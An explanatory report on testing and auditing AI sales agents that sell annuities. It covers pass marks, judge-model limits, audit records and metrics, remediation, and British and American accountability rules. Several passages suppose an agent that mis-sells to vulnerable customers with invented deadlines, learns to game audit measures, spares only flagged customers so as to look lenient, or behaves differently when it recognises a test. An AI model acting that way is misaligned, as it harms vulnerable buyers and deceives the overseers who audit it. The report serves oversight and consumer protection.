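Suppose a judge model reviews 10,000 contacts, 120 of which are mis-sales, and correctly classifies 79% of both the mis-sales and the sound contacts, like the best judges that Jiang and colleagues tested. It flags 95 of the mis-sales and misses 25, but it also flags about 2,075 sound contacts, so only about 4% of the contacts it flags are mis-sales.

Judges also tend to give higher ratings than people do. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 rated customer-service conversations more favourably than the people who had taken part in them. In Song and colleagues' study, judges gave the dementia simulator between 4.15 and 4.29 for fidelity, while experts gave it 3.7. These studies didn't test judges on sales pressure, but they are a reason to compare a judge's scores with human ratings before relying on them.

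Judge models are useful for deciding which transcripts people should read first. People should still read every matched pair used for the pass mark, and the deployer should mix in transcripts known to contain pressure to measure how many the readers miss.

### Testing again after every change

Retraining the agent, changing its script or updating the vendor's model can alter its selling strategy. The deployer should rerun the whole test plan after each change, using some old cases for comparison and some new ones that the developers haven't seen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a tool for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, but calls a model's recognition that it is being tested the blind spot of any such tool.

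Developers may keep adjusting an agent until it passes, so deployers should test the passing version on a second set of new cases. An agent that mis-sells in 1% of no-sale cases has about a 5% chance of handling 299 of them without a mistake. If a deployer tries ten such versions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

Software can score the no-sale and repeated-contact tests overnight. Reading 200 matched pairs takes one person about 11 working days, at ten minutes a transcript and six hours a day. A deployer that can't spare that time every month should retrain its agent less often.

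### A pass mark

For an annuity or another product that could do serious harm, a reasonable pass mark would be:

| Test | Size | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that should end without a sale | 299 for each vulnerable group | No completed orders |
| Matched conversations | 200 pairs for each sign of vulnerability | Serious pressure or a missing key fact in the vulnerable version alone in no more than 4 pairs |
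| Repeated contacts | 299 simulated customers | No harmful replacement and no sales contact after a clear refusal |
| Suitable sales | 100 willing customers, half of them with signs of vulnerability | At least 90 completed |
| Calls with actors | 59 | No mis-sale or serious pressure |

The agent has to pass all five, because a good average could hide a failure in one group. Meeting the first mark gives 95% confidence that the agent would mis-sell to fewer than 1% of customers like those in the test. In the example of 10,000 customers, that means fewer than 2 mis-sales to the 200 vulnerable customers, instead of 120. A 1% rate still isn't acceptable, since it would mean mis-selling to 200 vulnerable customers in a million calls. But showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 conversations for each group, and the independent gate and the reviewer's call should catch some of the remaining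 cases.

The limit of four pairs allows occasional mistakes. An agent that mistreats 1% of customers with a given sign would pass about 95% of the time, while one that mistreats 5% would pass about 3% of the time. If reviewers catch only 60% of serious faults, the deployer needs about 330 pairs for the same protection.

A good agent will sometimes fail a strict test. An agent that mis-sells in only 1 in 1,000 no-sale cases would fail the first test about a quarter of the time. The deployer can reduce this risk by running 473 cases and allowing one mis-sale, which gives the same confidence as long as the deployer chooses this option before testing starts.

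An agent can't pass by turning people away, because the test includes 90 suitable sales. The 59 calls with actors can only rule out a failure rate above 5%, but they test whether the agent still behaves well when it isn't talking to a machine. If it fails with the actors, the deployer should distrust the simulated results too, however good they are.

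## Auditing live sales and deciding who answers for them

An agent that passes its tests before launch can still mis-sell afterwards. Real customers behave differently from simulated ones, retraining can change the agent's selling strategy, and the harm from a mis-sold annuity may take years to appear. The deployer therefore has to keep auditing real sales, and someone has to be responsible for any mis-selling.

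### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor usually starts with a suspicious sale and works backwards to its cause. She needs six kinds of record.

| Record | What she can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts and recordings, including calls that ended without a sale | Whether the agent applied pressure, asked leading questions or turned people away |
| The agent's version and instructions on that day | Whether a change in the agent came just before a change in its sales |
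| The reward and the training data | Which ways of selling the training favoured |
| The suitability record | Whether the recorded facts match the customer's own words |
| Overrides by staff | Who released a blocked sale, and why |
| What happened to the customer later | Whether she cancelled, complained, paid a charge or needed the money |

Auditors should look closely at overrides because each one deliberately removes a safeguard. Suppose the ordering system blocks 400 sales in a quarter and staff release 60 of them. The auditor should check whether one person released most of the 60, and whether the releases cluster just before a sales target falls due.

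A language model can reply differently each time, so a single transcript doesn't show whether a bad reply was a fluke. If the deployer has kept the version of the agent that handled the call, the auditor can rerun it from the same point 100 times. She can then replace the customer's confused message with a clear one that asks the same thing, and run it another 100 times. If the agent invents a deadline in 40 replies to the confused message and 3 replies to the clear one, it is responding to the confusion.

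That check is impossible if the vendor has deleted the old model, so the deployer's contract should require the vendor to keep it. The contract should also give the auditor access to the training data. The FCA thinks firms should understand where that data came from and what its limits are, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026).

Firms also have to keep records long enough. SEC rules require American brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. Records of a sale like the widow's would need to be kept longer, because the surrender charge lasts eight years and she might not discover it until the seventh.

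### Seven measures and how to game them

Auditors can't read every transcript, so they also need figures that show them where to look. People can improve each of these figures without treating customers any better, and an agent may learn to do the same.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement share | Old contracts paying for new ones | Record replacements as new sales, or have the customer cash in the old contract a month earlier |
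| Early cancellation | Purchases that customers regret | Make cancelling difficult, or sell to people who won't notice |
| Surrender charges paid | Customers who needed money that a sale had tied up | Count only charges on the old contract, not those on the new one |
| Complaints, including those from relatives | Pressure and nasty surprises | Log complaints as "queries", or refuse to hear from relatives |
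| Repeat purchases | The same customer buying again and again | Spread the sales across several brands or members of a family |
| Sales by age | An age group that buys unusually often | Choose age bands that hide the difference |
| Sales by vulnerability flag | Flagged customers buying more than others | Avoid flagging people |

Complaints from relatives matter because a customer who has forgotten the call can't complain about it. The first sign of trouble may come when a daughter finds the contract in a drawer. Staff may not be allowed to discuss her mother's account with her, but they can write down what she says and check the sale.

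Vulnerability flags miss most vulnerable customers. *Vulnerable customers*, by Asthana and Lovegrove, cites an FCA review which found that 58% of them don't disclose their circumstances to financial firms. In the example of 10,000 customers, that would leave 116 of the 200 vulnerable customers without a flag. If the agent pressed only those 116, it would make about 70 mis-sales. Flagged customers would buy 10% of the time and everyone else 10.6%, so the agent would appear in the report to be going easy on vulnerable people.

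Personalised selling makes comparisons even harder. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) warns that optimising AI too hard for performance is likely to cause unintended results at scale, particularly as decisions become less comparable between customers.

Each month, someone outside the sales team could phone 100 randomly chosen buyers from three months earlier and ask what they bought and what it would cost them to leave. These calls are harder to game than any of the seven measures. The deployer shouldn't use the answers or the seven measures to train the agent, because they reliably reveal problems only while nobody gains by making them look good.

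### Replacements among older customers

Suppose an auditor compares an agent's annuity sales to two age groups. Of 1,000 sales to people under 65, 120 were replacements, or 12%. Of 1,000 sales to people over 75, 190 were replacements, or 19%. The gap is 7 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

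or 1.6 points. The gap is more than four times as large as that, and its 95% margin of error runs from about 4 points to 10. If the agent really sold replacements equally often to both groups, a gap this big would appear less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

The formula assumes that the sales are independent. If several of the 190 replacements went to the same people, the true margin of error is wider. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

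The gap might still have an innocent explanation, because only people who already own an annuity can replace one, and older people are more likely to own one. Suppose 380 of the younger buyers and 600 of the older ones already had an annuity. Then about 32% of the owners in each group made a replacement, and the gap disappears. In that case the agent would not be singling out older people, though it could still be selling too many replacements to everyone.

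If the gap remains among owners, the auditor should check four other explanations:

- Older buyers may have held their annuities for longer, so more of them could leave without a surrender charge. She can compare buyers whose old contracts had reached the same stage.
- More of the older buyers may have rung up to ask for an exchange. She can separate those calls from the ones the agent started.
- An insurer with mostly older customers may have cut its interest rates or got into financial trouble. She can compare people who left the same insurer.
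- The deployer may have given the agent a list of older people with annuities to call. This would explain the gap without excusing the deployer, since Prudential's salespeople allegedly picked their targets from company records in much the same way.

These adjustments can also hide harm. If the agent persuades confused customers to ring back, those calls will look as if the customers made them unprompted. An auditor who compares only calls of the same type will then miss part of the harm.

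### Reading the 310 transcripts

Even if the gap remains after all these checks, the figures don't show what the agent did, so someone has to read the transcripts of all 310 replacements. At ten minutes each and six hours a day, one person would need about nine working days.

The readers need to know about the customer's finances and plans, but they should judge each sale before they see her recorded age or the agent's written reason. They answer the same questions about every sale: who first suggested the exchange, whether the agent asked when the customer might need her money, whether it explained the surrender charge and the option of doing nothing, and whether anything she said contradicts the form.

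Here are two results they might get.

| | Under 65 | Over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | 120 | 190 |
| Mis-sales in the first result | 12 (10%) | 19 (10%) |
| Mis-sales in the second result | 12 (10%) | 85 (45%) |
| Sound replacements in the second result | 108 | 105 |

In the first result, the agent mis-sells a tenth of its replacements whatever the customer's age. The deployer has 31 bad sales to put right, but they don't explain the gap. In the second result, sound replacements make up almost the same share of sales in both groups, 10.8% and 10.5%, so the mis-sales account for the whole gap. The transcripts of those 85 calls should also show how the agent mis-sold, for example by pressing harder whenever someone repeated a question.

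Because a transcript may not show how confused a customer was, the readers should also phone some of the customers whose transcripts look sound.

This audit also leaves out buyers aged 65 to 75, and it could miss an agent that pressed a few vulnerable people of every age, since that would hardly change either percentage.

### After a bad finding

If the audit finds the second result, the deployer should act in this order:

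1. Stop. Suspend the agent's sales of annuities to everyone, and save its version, instructions and logs before anybody changes them. Switching back to last month's version is unsafe until someone has checked it for the same fault.
2. Contact the buyers. A person from outside the sales team should write to and phone everyone who bought a replacement from the faulty version, including people aged 65 to 75 and people who seem content.
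3. Reverse the sales. Restore the old contract if the old insurer agrees, and otherwise pay whatever it takes to leave the customer no worse off. For clear mis-sales, the deployer should make the offer itself, because forgetful customers are the least likely to fill in a claim form.
4. Retrain. Take the bad sales out of the training data and change the reward that favoured them. The agent then has to pass all its launch tests again, with new cases based on the bad calls.
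5. Report. Tell the regulator, the insurers involved and the vendor, which should warn other deployers that use the same model.

Reversing a sale can cost more than refunding a fee. If the deployer refunds only the widow's $2,800 surrender charge, her remaining $60,000 stays in the new annuity, where the weaker guarantee could eventually cost her $1,200 a year in interest. The deployer would have to match the old guarantee or pay her for its loss. It should also give up its $7,000 commission, or it will still profit from the mis-sale.

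Some reporting is already compulsory. British financial firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. American brokers must tell FINRA within 30 days of concluding that they have committed a serious or widespread violation. The NAIC's model annuity regulation encourages firms to put things right quickly for customers by letting states reduce or drop the penalties of those that do.

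### Who answers in Britain

Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality. The blame therefore has to fall on the deployer, its managers or the vendor.

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. Albu reports that financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible for following the rules even when a third party supplies the system. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and what risks it creates. They must also know what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

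Calling itself a technology company doesn't exempt a vendor from regulation. If its product gives financial advice or arranges credit, for example, the vendor may need its own FCA authorisation.

The managers' responsibility comes from the Senior Managers Regime, which assigns each key area of a firm to a named person. That person must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches. Mills thinks the regime works well when people make the decisions. He describes five human roles, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches while AI acts within limits. He expects firms at the observer stage to struggle to prove that anyone has meaningful control.

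A sales agent that completes orders without approval puts its managers in the observer role. If a reviewer has to approve each annuity sale, as in the widow's second call, the managers return to the approver role, where Mills thinks accountability is still clear. The review protects the manager as well as the customer, but only if it is more than a formality. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns that saying a person is "in the loop" won't be enough. The firm has to specify what that person does and sees, when they can step in, and how they record a disagreement.

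The FCA gave more detail on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Wraight (2026) reports in *Data Quality for AI Governance* that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*.

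Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Other lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

To help show that she took reasonable steps, a manager can keep a file recording that she approved the agent's reward, read its test results, saw the seven measures every month and acted when one looked wrong. She would struggle to make that case if she had never asked what the agent was rewarded for.

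### Who answers in the United States

American law has no equivalent single answer. Most of the duties come from older rules that apply to AI because they make no exception for it.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their business. In June 2024, FINRA reminded them that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and whether it builds an AI tool or buys one. The SEC came close to regulating sales rewards directly in 2023, when it proposed making brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so brokers' conflicts still fall under Regulation Best Interest, which has a gap around sellers that aren't natural persons.

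The rules for annuities are more specific about who is responsible. Under the NAIC's model regulation, an insurer may hire another company to supervise sales, but the insurer still has to correct any violations and can face penalties for them. Each year it must give senior managers a written report on how well the supervision works. In December 2023 the NAIC added a model bulletin on AI, in which it expects insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those from vendors. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it and mainly explains how existing insurance law applies to AI.

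State licensing laws can also identify a responsible person. Selling insurance requires a licence, and under the NAIC's model licensing act a licensed company must name a licensed individual responsible for its compliance. Legislators wrote these laws for people and companies, so it is less clear how they apply when software conducts the whole sale.

Outside finance, the general laws against unfair and deceptive practices don't require anyone to audit an agent's sales.

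### Duties in force and proposals

| | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | British senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Clearer guidance on what those steps are when AI acts by itself |
| Vendors | A vendor needs FCA authorisation if it carries out a regulated activity | Direct liability to customers for harm caused by its model |
| Audits | Insurers must review their own supervision in states that follow the NAIC's annuity model | Compulsory audits of sales agents by outsiders |
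| Registration | Financial firms and many salespeople need authorisation or a licence | A verified identity for each AI agent |

As Freshfields explains, the Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA's board but does not itself change any rules. One recommendation is a "trusted agent protocol", which would set out how firms identify AI agents and hold them accountable.

Registering sales agents would help investigators find every deployer that uses a faulty model. Registration wouldn't prove that an agent was safe. If a deployer retrained its agent monthly, the registered version would soon be out of date, so each entry would need a version history.

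Vendor liability is harder to get right. A vendor may be the only company that can see the training data, and one fault in its model can harm the customers of many deployers. But the deployer usually sets the commission and knows the customer's circumstances. A sensible rule would make each company answer for what it controlled. Under that rule, a vendor that trained its model on conversions couldn't blame the deployer for the effects of that training.

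The customer shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. It would be simpler for the deployer to compensate her first and then recover the vendor's share under their contract. The companies can agree in that contract who bears the cost, but they can't transfer the deployer's regulatory duties to the vendor.

Mills also recommends that the FCA use AI to look for patterns across firms, which could catch churning that no deployer's own audit would find. If three firms' agents each persuade the widow to exchange her annuity once, each firm sees a single replacement, and someone would need all three firms' records to see the repeated exchanges.

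### Cost, privacy and independence

Small firms should be able to afford such audits too. A firm with a tenth of the sales in the example would have 12 replacements among 100 younger buyers and 19 among 100 older ones. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, too large for the comparison to show much. But the firm could skip the statistics and read all 31 transcripts in about five hours, at a cost far below the $7,000 commission on one sale like the widow's.

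Checking the model itself is harder for a small firm, which may be unable to make a vendor open its training data. The vendor could pay for one outside audit and share it with every firm that uses the model. Each firm would still have to check its own sales, because the same model can behave very differently under another firm's instructions. A shop that sells $20 subscriptions can't spend ten minutes reviewing every sale, so it would do better to review a small random sample and offer easy refunds.

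Recorded calls are a serious privacy risk, since people mention illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Research for the Mills Review found that 68% of consumers worried about misuse of their data and 67% about a lack of protection, according to TLT. Recording calls helps protect customers but also creates more data that could be misused. The deployer can reduce that risk by keeping recordings away from the sales team, logging everyone who opens one, and deleting them once the complaints period ends.

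Some customers will refuse to be recorded, and states such as California require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording. If a customer refuses and the product is high-risk, the deployer should offer a human salesperson or a written conversation.

Another objection is that auditors go easy on the firms that pay them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept the firm's innocent explanations, much as an agent paid by commission has a reason to accept a customer's doubtful yes. British law already offers a partial remedy, since the FCA can order an expert report on a firm and choose the expert itself, while the firm pays. The same arrangement could work for audits of sales agents. The regulator could also test the auditor with planted mis-sales, as a deployer can test its reviewers.

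### Whether existing rules are enough

Many in the industry think new rules are unnecessary. No firm that responded to the Mills Review wanted to change the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability, and Mills concludes that the British framework is sound. Members of TheCityUK, which represents British financial firms, mostly wanted to know how the existing rules apply. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* records that some members favoured worked examples, particularly for supply chains with unregulated vendors, while others wanted more guidance only where there was evidence of a problem.

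They have a good case on who is responsible. A British firm whose agent mis-sold annuities to 85 older people would probably already be in breach of the Consumer Duty, and a new AI law would add little. Their case is weaker on proof, because the FCA can't easily hold a manager to account if the vendor has deleted the model and nobody recorded the reward. Requiring deployers to keep the six kinds of record and let inspectors see them would help enforce existing duties.

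Existing US rules leave larger gaps, because neither Regulation Best Interest nor Missouri's annuity rule clearly restricts an agent's sales reward. Better records would show regulators what an agent was rewarded for, but they wouldn't make the reward unlawful.
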